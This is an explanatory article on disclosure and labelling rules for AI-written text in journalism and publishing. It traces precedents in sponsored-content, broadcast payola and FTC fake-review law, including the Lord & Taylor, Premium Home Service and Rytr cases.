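# Disclosure rules for machine-written content in journalism and publishing

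## What a disclosure rule does and what it consists of

A disclosure rule requires someone to tell the audience a fact about a text's origin or purpose that they could not otherwise see. The visible or audible notice that does this is called a label. In many countries, advertisers who pay for articles that look like news and companies that pay people to recommend their products have had to disclose the payment for decades. Legislators, newsrooms, book publishers and online shops are now writing similar rules for text from generative AI models, which compose new text on request and power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

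A case from Berlin in June 2026 shows what kind of information a disclosure rule is meant to give readers. The daily newspaper Tagesspiegel had been printing opinion columns by Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, its former publisher and editor-in-chief and one of its most famous commentators. Casdorff had used AI to compose some of them. "I used AI in the texts. I should have made that clear," he said, according to *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026), a report by the German international broadcaster DW. The editors took several columns offline and stopped publishing new ones until further notice. Readers had seen Casdorff's name on the columns, but nobody had told them that software had supplied some of the wording, how much it had supplied, or whether the judgment was his or the model's.

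The complaint against Casdorff did not depend on a factual error. Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW that people buy newspapers for particular authors' expertise and perspective, and that the public could well see undisclosed AI opinion pieces as deception.

### Why require disclosure instead of banning the practice

Consumer law calls a fact material if it is likely to change what a reader or buyer decides. The best-known version of this test comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning "likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision" about a product or service.

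The origin of a text can be material even when every sentence in it is true. In a policy on disguised advertising, the FTC (2016) explained that knowing the source of a message typically affects how much weight people give it. For the same reason, the FTC treats an advertisement in a misleading format as deceptive even if its claims about the product are accurate. This reasoning could easily extend to AI-written text, but not automatically. Someone who subscribes for a commentator's judgment has an obvious reason to care whether a model supplied it, but it is much less clear that anyone would act differently on learning that a model had turned a table of football results into sentences. The FTC's test also concerns purchases, whereas readers of an article mostly decide whether to believe it.

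Materiality alone would not justify a legal duty if readers could easily find out for themselves how a text was written. They can check a date or a quotation with some effort, but they cannot watch the text being written. "As a reader, you generally don't have a way to know," the computer scientist Mohit Iyyer told Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, in *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, after his team's audit had flagged AI text in about 9% of American newspaper articles. A disclosure rule puts the duty on the publisher, who either knows already or can find out with almost no effort by asking the writer.

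A ban would solve the same problem more crudely, because it would also stop uses that harm nobody and that some readers want, such as a storm warning published within minutes or a translation for an audience too small to pay for a translator. Disclosure keeps the practice legal and lets readers decide how much weight to give the text. It suits practices that can be done honestly. For example, an article that an advertiser paid for can still be worth reading once the reader knows who paid. A ban makes more sense for reviews by invented customers, which nobody would post if they had to disclose that the customer didn't exist.

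### The seven parts of a rule

A disclosure rule has to settle seven things, and weakness in any one can make a seemingly strict rule fail: what must be disclosed, the threshold that triggers the duty, who must make the disclosure, the form and timing of the label, the exemptions, the means of proof, and the penalty.

A label on sponsored content means that somebody with an interest in the article paid for it, but an AI label could mean that a model wrote most of the words, that a model had some part in the text, or that no person checked it. A text can easily fit one of these descriptions and not the others. Much of the disagreement about labels comes from people who have different descriptions in mind.

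The threshold is the amount of machine-written content that triggers disclosure. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), a bill that both houses of the state legislature passed in 2026, covers news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The bill doesn't define "substantially" or set a percentage, so an editor with a half-rewritten AI draft would have to guess whether a court would consider it covered.

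A disclosure rule must also specify who discloses, and that is not always the obvious person. Authors who publish their own books through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing service (KDP) must report AI-generated text, images and translations to Amazon under Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*. The guidelines do not require anyone to tell buyers, so an author can comply fully without readers learning that a book contains AI-generated material.

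The form and timing of a label determine whether the audience is likely to see it. The New York bill would put it at the top of the page or at the start of a recording. The Plain Dealer, the largest newspaper in Cleveland, prints its AI notice at the foot of the article, where readers who stop halfway won't see it. Labels also vary in length. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on readers' trust, used a one-sentence label ("This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool") and a paragraph-long one that listed the tool's tasks, mentioned a review by human editors and gave an address for reporting errors.

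Exemptions exclude some of the texts that the threshold covers. The most important one for publishers is in the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Act has required a label on AI text about matters of public interest, unless people have reviewed the text's substance and someone holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. An exemption like this can exclude most of the texts above the threshold, because a newspaper that edits its copy properly may never need the label.

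AI use is harder to prove than the payments covered by older disclosure law. A payment for an article leaves an invoice and a bank transfer, but a chatbot session may leave nothing outside the writer's own account, and the finished article seldom shows whether AI was used. The New York bill would let the state's attorney general issue subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence, and would not require proof that any reader suffered harm. Subpoenas help only if records exist, so *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the paper behind the audit, includes a proposal that reporters log their use of AI as they write.

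The last part of a disclosure rule is the penalty. New York's would be $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. A large publisher would hardly notice these fines, but a court could also order it to stop. The maximum fine under the EU's Act is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Damage to reputation can matter more than either fine. Casdorff lost his column, at least for a time, for breaking his newspaper's own guidelines.

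### AI-generated and AI-assisted text

Most thresholds depend on whether text is AI-generated or AI-assisted. In AI-generated text, a generative model produced most of the wording. In AI-assisted text, a person did most of the writing and used AI for part of the work, such as editing or research. These definitions are easy to apply at the extremes but quickly become difficult, as three ordinary newsroom jobs show.

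Amazon counts error-checking as assistance and does not require disclosure. The European Commission (2026) takes a similar view in its guidelines on the AI Act, which discuss a related duty for companies that supply AI systems to build machine-readable marks into the output. Correcting grammar and spelling needs no mark, but rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning does. This distinction is hard to apply because a chatbot will do both in the same conversation. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, recounts that the Australian news site Crikey removed four articles by a contributor who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, check spelling and suggest subheadings, and in some cases to "ask for better phrasings". A critic had accused her of letting AI write much of one piece. Each accepted phrasing is a small edit, and no single edit turns the writer's text into the model's.

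Translation is also hard to classify, because the model produces every word but the facts, the argument and the order of the paragraphs come from a person. Amazon classes it as AI-generated text. The European Commission's guidelines list AI translation with spell-checking among the minor alterations that need no machine-readable mark. But the same guidelines give a translated article that a person has reviewed as an example of text exempt from the publisher's separate duty to label, which seems to imply that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest would need a label. The same translation may therefore count as a minor alteration for the company that supplies the AI and as manipulated text for the newspaper that prints it.

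A model can also draft a whole article from a reporter's notes. The reporter makes the calls, collects the quotations and types up rough notes, and then the reporter or an editor corrects the model's draft. Under Amazon's rule, the firmest available, text created by an AI tool remains AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". The Plain Dealer uses gentler wording for its AI-drafted stories. According to The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026), they carry a reporter's name beside the words "Advance Local Express Desk", and a note at the foot says they were produced "with assistance from AI tools" and reviewed by staff. The note is accurate about the review, but "assistance" is an odd word for writing the draft, and a reader could reasonably picture something closer to a spell-check.

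The blunter label, "AI-generated", can also mislead. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a paper on the design of labels for news, cites earlier findings that readers take it to mean that no person had any input, which is false if a reporter spent two days gathering the story. A two-way split describes such a text poorly because it assumes that wording, reporting and judgment always have the same origin. The paper therefore builds on labels that describe how people and AI shared the work. These are more informative, but they take more effort to read and would give a regulator more to verify.

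### Three aims that a label may serve

People who call for labels want different things from them, and a rule that serves one aim well may do little for another.

Disclosure rules most commonly aim to prevent deception. The European Commission wants people to know when they are reading AI-generated content so that they can make informed decisions and adjust how much they trust it. On this view, the harm is a false belief about where a text came from, even if the text is accurate. Careful fact-checking would not have fixed the problem with the Casdorff columns, because readers were wrong about whose opinion they were reading.

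A label can also warn of errors. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. In 2024 Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several New York state lawmakers. Two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, later introduced a bill, separate from the news bill, that would have made AI platforms warn users of possible inaccuracy. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, partly because it would have applied even to artistic content that nobody takes for fact. Such a warning does not reveal hidden authorship, because chatbot users already know that a machine is answering.

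If disclosure is a warning, there is much less to warn about once a competent person has checked the facts. The EU's exemption for reviewed text makes most sense on this reading. The German Press Council, the press's self-regulatory body, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It holds that newsrooms bear full responsibility for whatever they publish, however it was produced, and that a labelling requirement for AI text is unnecessary. Neither position would have helped Casdorff's readers. If the EU rule had already applied in June 2026, an editor's review of the substance of his columns could have made it lawful to print them without a label.

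The third aim is to protect the work of human writers. New York's news bill is unusually explicit about this. Its findings cite false content and plagiarism, but also a "strong interest in the preservation of human news work" and an urgent need to stop companies using AI at the expense of reporters, editors and other staff. The Writers Guild of America East, a union that campaigned for the bill, described it as requiring disclosure "when news is not generated by a human being". With such a label, readers who prefer human reporting can choose it, and publishers have one less reason to replace the people who produce it.

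The aims differ most over trust. If a label makes readers trust an accurate article less, an effect known as a trust penalty, a publisher that labels out of honesty will see that as a drawback, while a union defending its members' jobs may be content with it. Patricia Fahy, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, presented it as a way to protect the public's trust in reporting, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026).

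Deciding between these hopes depends partly on questions of law and past practice. How well have the older rules on sponsored content and fake reviews worked? Why does the public accept ghostwriting, in which one person writes what another signs, in some settings and not in others? How do the EU, New York and publishers' own codes specify the seven parts, and can an American state force a newspaper to print a label? The other questions are empirical. Do readers notice and understand labels? Do labels change how far people trust a text, or what they then read, share and buy? When a publisher does not disclose machine-written text, can anyone reliably detect it?

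## Sponsored content: the rules and how they have been enforced

In the late nineteenth century, American newspapers sold "reading notices", advertisements that companies wrote about themselves and editors printed in the style of news. *Why and How to Regulate Native Advertising in Online News Publications* (Bakshi, 2015) reports that advertisers paid at least double the ordinary rate for them. A retail advertising manual of the period explained that the "public reads them as matters of news and not as items of advertising." In a mid-twentieth-century test, Reader's Digest ran the same text for a salt substitute once laid out as an ordinary advertisement and once as a magazine article, and the article version brought in 81% more orders.

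### The Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912

Congress first acted against reading notices through the post office. Newspapers and magazines could use second-class mail, which cost a small fraction of the letter rate because Congress wanted news to circulate widely. Publications designed mainly for advertising did not qualify, but postal clerks could not tell from the page who had paid for an article. By 1905 the post office had 40 clerks reviewing publications full-time. A year later the official in charge still estimated that more than 60% of the newspapers and up to 80% of the magazines receiving the subsidy were not entitled to it.

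The Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912 shifted the work of identifying paid articles from clerks to publishers, who already knew which articles were paid for. If anyone had paid or promised money or "other valuable consideration" for an article, the publisher had to mark it plainly with the word "advertisement" or face a fine of $50 to $500. A companion provision required publishers to file sworn statements of who owned and edited their papers. The marking rule is unusually clear for a disclosure rule. It specifies who must disclose and what wording to use, and it applies to any paid article, regardless of how much of it the sponsor wrote.

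Two New York newspaper publishers sued, arguing that the law regulated journalism and had nothing to do with the mail. They noted that the Post Office Department itself had protested against it. In Lewis Publishing v. Morgan (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act by reading it narrowly, as conditions on the privilege of using the cheap second-class mail rate. The government had told the Court that it charged eighty times as much for letters as for newspapers and lost about $70 million a year on second-class mail. The Court held that Congress could attach conditions to such a subsidy if they served the subsidy's purpose. Since the cheap rate had never been meant for publications that were mainly advertising, Congress could require publishers who used it to identify the advertising they carried.

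The publishers' best argument was that a paper that printed an unmarked advertisement faced a criminal fine rather than the loss of its cheap postage, which made the rule look like ordinary regulation of the press. The Court answered that a paper commits this offense after gaining the cheap rate, so Congress needed a penalty suited to that stage. This is not entirely convincing, because the companion provision did withdraw that privilege from papers that failed to file their ownership statements on time.

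The Court stressed that it was not approving "any general regulation of what should be published in newspapers". Its reasoning therefore provides limited support for a law that requires a label without offering publishers anything in return, as New York's bill on AI-written news would.

In April 2026 the U.S. Code's *Editorials and Other Matter as "Advertisements"* still made it an offence for an editor or publisher to print paid matter without the word "advertisement". Congress replaced the $500 maximum fine with the general scale of federal fines in 1994. There is little sign of enforcement. One legal database lists a single related decision under that section, from a Florida small claims court in 1966. This is only weak evidence, because such a list would miss prosecutions that ended without a published opinion, but a rule in regular use would normally have left more case law in over a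 century.

Bakshi nevertheless credits the Act with a rapid decline in reading notices. That could have happened without many prosecutions, because publishers depended on the post office for cheap postage and had reason not to antagonise it. They could also afford to comply, since newspapers' advertising revenue grew from an estimated $30 million in 1880 to $850 million in 1920. The effect of the law is hard to separate from that of prosperity, and the later history suggests that money mattered a good deal. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to $22 billion in 2012. In 2013, 73% of the members of a trade association of large online publishers were selling native advertising, which is sponsored content styled like the surrounding editorial content.

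The 1912 rule covers publications "entered as second class mail", so it does not apply to most of this material, which is published on websites.

### Broadcasting and the payola scandal

Congress copied the postal rule when it began to regulate radio. Like publishers, stations were profiting from something the public had given them, in their case a frequency. The Radio Act of 1927 required them to announce who had paid for or supplied a broadcast. Representative Emanuel Celler tried to require stations to use the word "advertising", as newspapers had to, but failed. According to Kielbowicz and Lawson's *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting* (2004), the rule made little difference for nearly twenty years because early radio sponsors paid so that listeners would hear their names.

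The first sustained enforcement concerned politics. In 1958 a Senate committee was hearing evidence about a long strike at Kohler, a manufacturer of bathroom fittings. The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby that wanted to discredit the unions, paid a Washington television station to make hour-long daily summaries of the testimony. It offered the films to other stations for $475 and, when they declined to pay, gave them away. The accompanying script named the Washington station as the source and did not mention the association.

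The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, issued decisions covering at least 28 stations that had shown the films. It held that a free film counted as payment and that news reports were not exempt. It also held that stations should have asked where the material came from, even if they had only relayed another station's broadcast and never dealt with the association. The FCC decided that none of the stations had broken the rules wilfully, and it put a note in each station's file to be considered when its licence came up for renewal.

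A much larger breach was already common in the music business, where record promoters secretly paid disc jockeys to play particular songs, a practice known as payola. It came to public attention in 1959, when a House committee investigating rigged television quizzes received a letter alleging that bribery decided much of what radio stations played. Witnesses described payments, mostly in cash, that ranged from a few dollars to hundreds of dollars a song. Some disc jockeys had more than doubled their salaries. In television, a department store had paid the producer of The $64,000 Question, a popular quiz, $10,000 to have one of its employees appear on the show and mention the store.

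The industry had known about payola for years, and the FCC already had a rule that covered much of it. Kielbowicz and Lawson attribute the FCC's neglect of the problem partly to commissioners who disliked interfering with programmes and were too friendly with broadcasters. The chairman, John Doerfer, had accepted favours from a broadcasting company with business before the FCC. He resigned in March 1960, after Congress learned that he had lied about his continuing contacts with the company. Kielbowicz and Lawson also give a less discreditable reason. Outside studios and production firms now made many of the programmes, so someone could insert a hidden promotion long before a show reached the station that broadcast it.

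The reforms that followed show how difficult it is to apply "valuable consideration" when the payment isn't money. That same March, the FCC announced that free records and free props would require an on-air disclosure. Almost every radio station accepted free records, and broadcasters complained that they would have to interrupt the music to say who had supplied each disc. Congress sided with them. It consulted industry lawyers in drafting its 1960 amendments, which exempted free goods unless the supplier got a mention beyond what using the goods reasonably required. A programme could show a donated typewriter on a newsreader's desk without an announcement, but a lingering close-up of the brand name might require one.

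The amendments also extended the duty to disclose beyond the stations to people involved in production. Newspapers that buy syndicated or freelance copy have a similar problem with AI, because the person who knows how the text was written may not work for the publisher.

In 1961 the FCC suggested that stations should also disclose when they promoted something in which they, their owners or their staff had a financial interest. A law firm acting for sixteen clients jokingly asked whether a comedian's routine about telephones would oblige a station to announce that its janitor owned shares in AT&T. The serious objection was that stations would have had to keep track of everyone's investments and check every script for anything that promoted them. The industry defeated the proposal, and the sponsorship rules have changed little since 1963. The FCC's *Sponsorship identification; list retention;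 related requirements* (2019) requires a station to announce that somebody paid for or supplied the material, and who it was.

Later penalties have varied, but both of the following fines would be small for a large broadcaster. In 2011 the FCC fined Fox's television station in Minneapolis $4,000 for showing footage of a new convertible without saying that General Motors had supplied the footage. In 2014 it fined a Chicago radio station $44,000 for airing paid announcements that sounded like a newscast.

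### The Federal Trade Commission's approach

Most online advertising falls outside both the postal rule and the broadcasting rule. In the United States, the FTC regulates it under a general ban on deceptive practices and prescribes no single label. One of the FTC's first cases, in 1917, involved the Vacuum Cleaner Specialty Company of New York, which circulated what looked like an independent ranking of vacuum cleaners. The ranking consistently put the Imperial brand ahead of its rivals and did not mention that Imperial cleaners were made specially for the company, which kept nearly all the profit on them. The FTC ordered the company to stop circulating the ranking, and it complied.

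The FTC's Endorsement Guides follow the same reasoning in explaining how the ban applies to people and organisations that recommend products. The 2009 version, which the FTC revised again in 2023, covered bloggers who received money or gifts for praising a product. The guides require disclosure of any connection between the endorser and the seller that could affect how people judge the endorsement. The FTC claimed the power to hold both the advertiser and the publisher liable if nobody disclosed it. The guides also set a higher standard for expert organisations, whose recommendations are supposed to reflect a genuine evaluation. Bakshi argues that a newspaper carrying a disguised advertisement for a product would very probably violate this standard.

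Native advertising proved harder to define. At an FTC workshop in December 2013, everyone from the industry agreed that readers should know when they were looking at advertising, but the panellists could not agree on what counted as advertising. Some thought that any payment for an article should require a label. Others would have exempted paid articles that contained nothing about the advertiser's products. They also disagreed on wording, and phrases such as "sponsored by" and "presented by" had no standard meaning.

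The FTC's policy on native advertising followed in December 2015. Congress had required a specific word in 1912, but the FTC considers what a reasonable consumer would understand from the material as a whole. This test can be applied to new formats, and it prevents advertisers from relying on a label that few people would see or understand. It also leaves publishers less certain whether they comply. Instead of checking for the word "advertisement", as they could in 1913, they have to predict how readers will interpret a badge or a typeface, and experiments show that many readers miss such cues.

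In January 2013, The Atlantic published an article that shows why a label may not be enough. The Church of Scientology had written and paid for the piece, which celebrated the Church's expansion under its leader, David Miscavige. It appeared in the same typeface and layout as the magazine's journalism, with a small yellow badge that read "Sponsor Content". The magazine's marketing staff had also removed critical reader comments, which readers could not have learned from the badge. After an outcry, the magazine withdrew the article and issued a statement that began "We screwed up."

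### Lord & Taylor

The FTC brought its first native-advertising case less than three months after issuing the policy, according to *FTC Settles First Native Advertising Case Against Fashion Retailer* (2016), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The defendant was Lord & Taylor, an American department-store chain that had launched a clothing line for young women over a weekend in March 2015.

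The campaign had two hidden parts. Lord & Taylor paid the online fashion magazine Nylon to run an article about the collection and post a photograph of one of the dresses on Instagram. The retailer edited the article and approved the photograph's caption, but neither the article nor the post disclosed the payment. Lord & Taylor also gave the same paisley dress to 50 fashion influencers and paid each $1,000 to $4,000 to post a picture of themselves wearing it.

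The influencers' contracts required them to name Lord & Taylor's Instagram account and use the hashtag "#DesignLab", and the company approved every post in advance. It did not require them to disclose that they were paid, and none did. Followers could see where the dress came from but could easily have assumed the influencer had chosen it. The posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users in two days, and the dress sold out.

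The FTC charged the retailer with deceiving consumers through both the Nylon placements and the influencers' posts. Lord & Taylor settled in March 2016 without paying a fine. The order prohibited it from presenting paid advertising as independent, required it to make sure its influencers disclosed payment, and set up a programme to monitor future campaigns. The FTC made the order final after public comment. Only later violations could bring civil penalties, of up to $16,000 each.

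The financial risk of a first offence was therefore small. The influencers' fees totalled between $50,000 and $200,000, and Lord & Taylor kept whatever it had earned from the dress, which sold out. The order gave other advertisers an example of what the FTC considered deceptive and exposed the company to bad publicity, but neither would necessarily discourage a business that expected not to be caught.

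The FTC's authority also covers only commercial speech, roughly speech that promotes a product or service. Bakshi gives the example of a hypothetical sportswear company. The FTC could act if the company paid a newspaper to run an ad for its new shoes disguised as an article, but it might well have no power to intervene if the company paid for articles about why team sports are good for people and didn't mention shoes. Readers would be just as wrong about who was addressing them in both cases. Most news articles don't promote a product or service, so they fall outside the FTC's authority whether a person or a model writes them.

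European law is stricter in one respect, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats paid promotion disguised as editorial content as unfair in all circumstances. An authority does not have to show that the disguise was likely to change anyone's decision. Britain adopted the same ban as a member state and kept it after leaving, but the ban applies only to traders promoting products. Asquith and Fraser's *A Critical Analysis of Attempts to Regulate Native Advertising and Influencer Marketing* (2020) found that regulators in Britain, Canada and the United States all took a "narrow" approach to disguised promotion between 2010 and 2020, which the advertising industry had helped to establish in the early 1900s.

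The industry also does much of the routine policing in the United States itself. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body, hears complaints from consumers and competitors and has issued about 200 decisions a year on advertising of all kinds. Advertisers take part voluntarily, but the division can refer them to the FTC if they refuse to comply.

### Why hidden payments can be proved

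Lord & Taylor would have found it hard to deny the arrangement. It had signed contracts with the influencers, paid them and approved their wording, and at each step at least one other party could keep a copy. The contracts were especially useful because they showed that the retailer had specified the hashtag but not a disclosure. In the Kohler case, too, investigators could trace the films from station to station back to the association that had paid for them.

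Hidden cash payments to disc jockeys for playing songs were harder to trace, and Congress relied heavily on testimony from people who had paid or received them. The hardest case was Dick Clark, the host of the television music show American Bandstand. Clark denied breaking any rules and did not take money from outside firms to play their songs, but he had financial interests in music publishers, record companies and a talent agency, so he profited when songs he featured became popular.

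Investigators had no payment to trace, so they examined what the programmes had aired. Statisticians compared how often songs and performers appeared on American Bandstand with whether Clark had a stake in them. The committee's staff concluded that he had pushed songs in which he had an interest, but a statistician Clark had hired contested the analysis. ABC, which broadcast the show, made him sell his music businesses. The sale removed the conflict of interest but did not settle the dispute over the analysis.

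Proving that a newspaper has printed undisclosed AI text is usually more like the Clark case than the Lord & Taylor case. Without a log or an admission from the writer, an investigator has to rely on patterns in the published text.

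## Fake reviews: a ban on false authorship

An investigator who suspects a seller of faking its reviews also starts from published text, but has the easier task of finding out whether the customer exists and had the experience the review describes. American law bans reviews that fail this test, whatever tools the writer used.

Labelling a fake review "AI-generated" would not make it acceptable, because the review could only be useful as evidence of an experience, and nobody had the experience it describes. Shoppers could not tell this from the label, since real customers also use AI to write reviews.

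When the FTC proposed a rule on reviews in 2023, one member of the public suggested that, instead of a ban, websites could warn shoppers that some of their reviews might be paid for or might not come from genuine customers. The FTC's final rule, *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), rejected this commenter's view that a ban was unnecessary. A general warning would have been little use to shoppers, because it would have cast doubt on every review on the page without showing which ones to ignore.

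### What the Consumer Review Rule prohibits

The Consumer Review Rule (16 CFR Part 465) took effect on October 21, 2024. It forbids businesses to create or sell reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer's experience was. The same ban covers testimonials, the endorsements that companies put in their advertising. A business also breaks the rule if it buys a false review of its own products, or gets one from its staff or their close relatives, when it knew or should have known that the review was false.

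The rule counts individuals who sell goods or services as businesses, so it covers brokers and freelancers who sell fake reviews. It does not make ordinary customers liable for honest reviews, even paid ones.

The text of the rule never mentions AI, but the FTC says in a footnote to its explanation that "AI-generated reviews are covered by the final rule". The footnote is about people who use AI to produce large numbers of realistic fakes quickly and cheaply. The rule's prohibitions concern the reviewer and their experience, not the wording, so a review written by a model does not automatically break it, though the quoted phrase alone could suggest otherwise.

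An earlier draft would have banned any review or testimonial by someone who "does not exist". Advertising groups objected that this would catch satire, and the FTC accepted that it might also catch virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that some companies use to promote products on social media. The FTC therefore limited the ban to material misrepresentations. A company can still use an openly fictional character in its marketing, as long as it does not mislead people into thinking the character is a real customer.

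Other parts of the rule cover real customers and their opinions. A shop may not offer a discount only for five-star reviews, even if it discloses the offer. A company may not present a review site it controls as independent, or claim that the reviews on its website are complete after removing the negative ones. In an earlier investigation, the FTC found more than 4,500 merchants that automatically published only four- and five-star reviews.

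The rule allows company insiders to review their company's products if they disclose the connection. A manager may have used a product for years and honestly like it, and that review can be useful to shoppers who know about the connection. The disclosure must be difficult to miss, and online it must be unavoidable, so it can't be behind a link. The FTC suggests that describing a product as "my company's" or "my wife's company's" could be enough. Disclosure would not excuse a manager who falsely claimed to have used the product. The FTC's older Endorsement Guides still cover influencers whose only link to a company is payment.

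### Knowledge and penalties

One of the main disputes during the drafting was how much a business must know about a false review to be liable for it. The rule sets no knowledge requirement for a business that writes fake reviews itself, since it would almost certainly know they were fake. A business that buys reviews might not know, because a broker may have said they were genuine. Amazon wanted the FTC to hold buyers liable only if they knew that a review was fake or "consciously avoided" finding out. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wanted no knowledge requirement. The FTC settled on "knew or should have known", reasoning that it would be unfair to punish a company for a testimonial it had no reason to doubt.

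To win civil penalties, the FTC must also prove that the business knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances made this plain. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC issued the rule. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to suspected violators, puts it at $53,088. Courts decide how to count violations and can set much lower amounts.

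Fake reviews were already illegal under the general ban on deceptive practices, but the FTC had trouble getting money from those who posted them. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's quickest way to get compensation for consumers. Without a specific rule, the FTC had to win an administrative case and then prove dishonest or fraudulent conduct in a separate federal lawsuit. Under the rule, it can seek compensation and penalties in a single lawsuit. A company that fakes reviews therefore risks a fine for a first offence, a risk Lord & Taylor did not face in 2016.

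### A polished review and fifty invented customers

Suppose a customer buys a kettle, finds it quiet but slow, and asks a chatbot to turn clumsy notes into a readable review. The customer is real, used the kettle and reports what happened, so the review is lawful even if the model chose nearly every word. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became the agency's chairman, went a little further and argued that consumers may let AI write a first draft, even an inaccurate one, if they remove the errors before posting it.

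The customer might miss an error in what the model writes. If the model adds that the kettle still works perfectly after a year, when the customer has owned it for a week, the review would misstate the customer's experience. The rule would not apply to the customer, who isn't selling anything, but the kettle's manufacturer could be liable if it had paid for the review and should have noticed the mistake.

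If a seller asks the same chatbot for fifty reviews and posts them under fifty invented names, every review breaks the rule. The FTC's explanation gives a very similar example without AI, in which a business employs one real consumer to write fifty reviews under different names. If a court counted each review as a separate violation, the maximum penalty at the December 2025 rate would be about $2.65 million.

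A labelling rule based on who wrote the words would treat the customer and the seller alike, because a model wrote most of the text in both cases. The Consumer Review Rule distinguishes them without having to define where AI assistance ends and AI generation begins, because a review makes a factual claim about its author's experience. Most journalism makes no such claim. Casdorff, the Berlin columnist, was a real person and may have held every opinion in the columns published under his name, so a similar test would not have covered what his readers objected to.

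### Enforcement before and after the rule

The FTC pursued false testimonials long before online reviews existed. In 1979 it acted against National Systems Corporation over testimonials about the jobs its schools' graduates had found. A 1990 case against Twin Star Productions concerned endorsements of a weight-loss product, a baldness treatment and an impotence treatment. In 2017, a century after its case about a vacuum-cleaner ranking, the FTC took action against trampoline sellers who ran review sites they presented as independent.

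On December 22, 2025, fourteen months after the new rule took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. Patterson, a lawyer at the firm Covington, describes the letters as the first public enforcement step under the rule. The FTC had relied on consumer complaints and information from the companies. One example in the letter template is a company that paid employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family. The FTC made no formal finding in the letters, but it gave each company five business days to explain how it would comply.

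The FTC later settled with TruHeight over alleged violations of the rule, according to Covington's blog Inside Privacy. TruHeight sells supplements that it says make children and teenagers taller.

A much larger case began on May 11, 2026, when the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner, Yosef Bernath. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that this Chicago-area company posed as thousands of local electricians, plumbers and heating firms across the United States. The Justice Department counts more than 15,000 fake business profiles. One Texas customer whose electrician never came drove to the address in the profile and found a donut shop. Calls to the profiles' local-looking phone numbers went mostly to call centres abroad, where staff charged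 for a visit and then tried, often unsuccessfully, to find a contractor.

Fake five-star reviews made the profiles convincing and buried real customers' complaints. In or around January 2024, a "Lance Smith" posted 29 of them for electrical firms that Premium Home Service had made up in different cities. Several praised a "highly skilled" team in nearly the same sentences, and one of the owner's replies thanked "James". Ten accounts that posted positive reviews had email addresses at a university in Thailand, and another ten had addresses at one in Kenya. Two five-star reviewers of an Illinois electrical firm used photographs from the online profiles of a North Carolina professor and a former executive in Virginia.

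The repeated phrases look like the work of a template or a chatbot, but the complaint does not mention AI and did not need to. Its best evidence is that the company's customer database had no record of Lance Smith, and that the defendants admitted knowing third parties had created reviews "which were not legitimately produced by customers". A more careful faker could have removed the clue in the wording by asking a chatbot to write every review in a different style, but Lance Smith would still have been missing from the database. An investigator who suspects undisclosed AI in a newspaper column has no comparable record to check.

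The timing of the reviews could limit the penalties. The fake reviews for which the complaint gives dates are from December 2023 and January 2024, before the rule took effect, so only the general ban applied to them. The plaintiffs also allege that the defendants kept faking reviews after the FTC demanded information from them in February 2024. To win penalties under the rule, the plaintiffs will have to show that the faking continued beyond October 2024.

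The defendants still face far greater potential costs than Lord & Taylor did. The complaint alleges the scheme took tens of millions of dollars from well over 100,000 customers, and it seeks compensation for them as well as penalties. It names Bernath personally, so closing the company would not end the case. Meador (2026), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, promised to keep pushing for civil penalties and individual liability in cases of serious misconduct. Minnesota's attorney general filed a similar lawsuit at the same time.

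### Rytr and liability for a writing tool

Stopping fake reviews one seller at a time is slow. In 2024 the FTC tried to act earlier, against Rytr, a company whose software could write them. Rytr sold AI writing tools for more than 40 kinds of text, including emails, poems and job descriptions. One tool, "Testimonial & Review", turned a product title or a few keywords into a finished review. Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month.

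The FTC filed its complaint in September 2024, a month before the Consumer Review Rule took effect, and relied on its general powers. It argued that Rytr had given subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, a legal theory that makes a supplier responsible for helping others mislead the public. It also called the service an unfair practice likely to fill the market with fake reviews.

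The FTC's main factual point was that Rytr's tool generated reviews with specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so the reviews would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. According to Rytr's records, some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC concluded that the tool had little or no legitimate use, and said shoppers could not protect themselves, because the reviews looked authentic.

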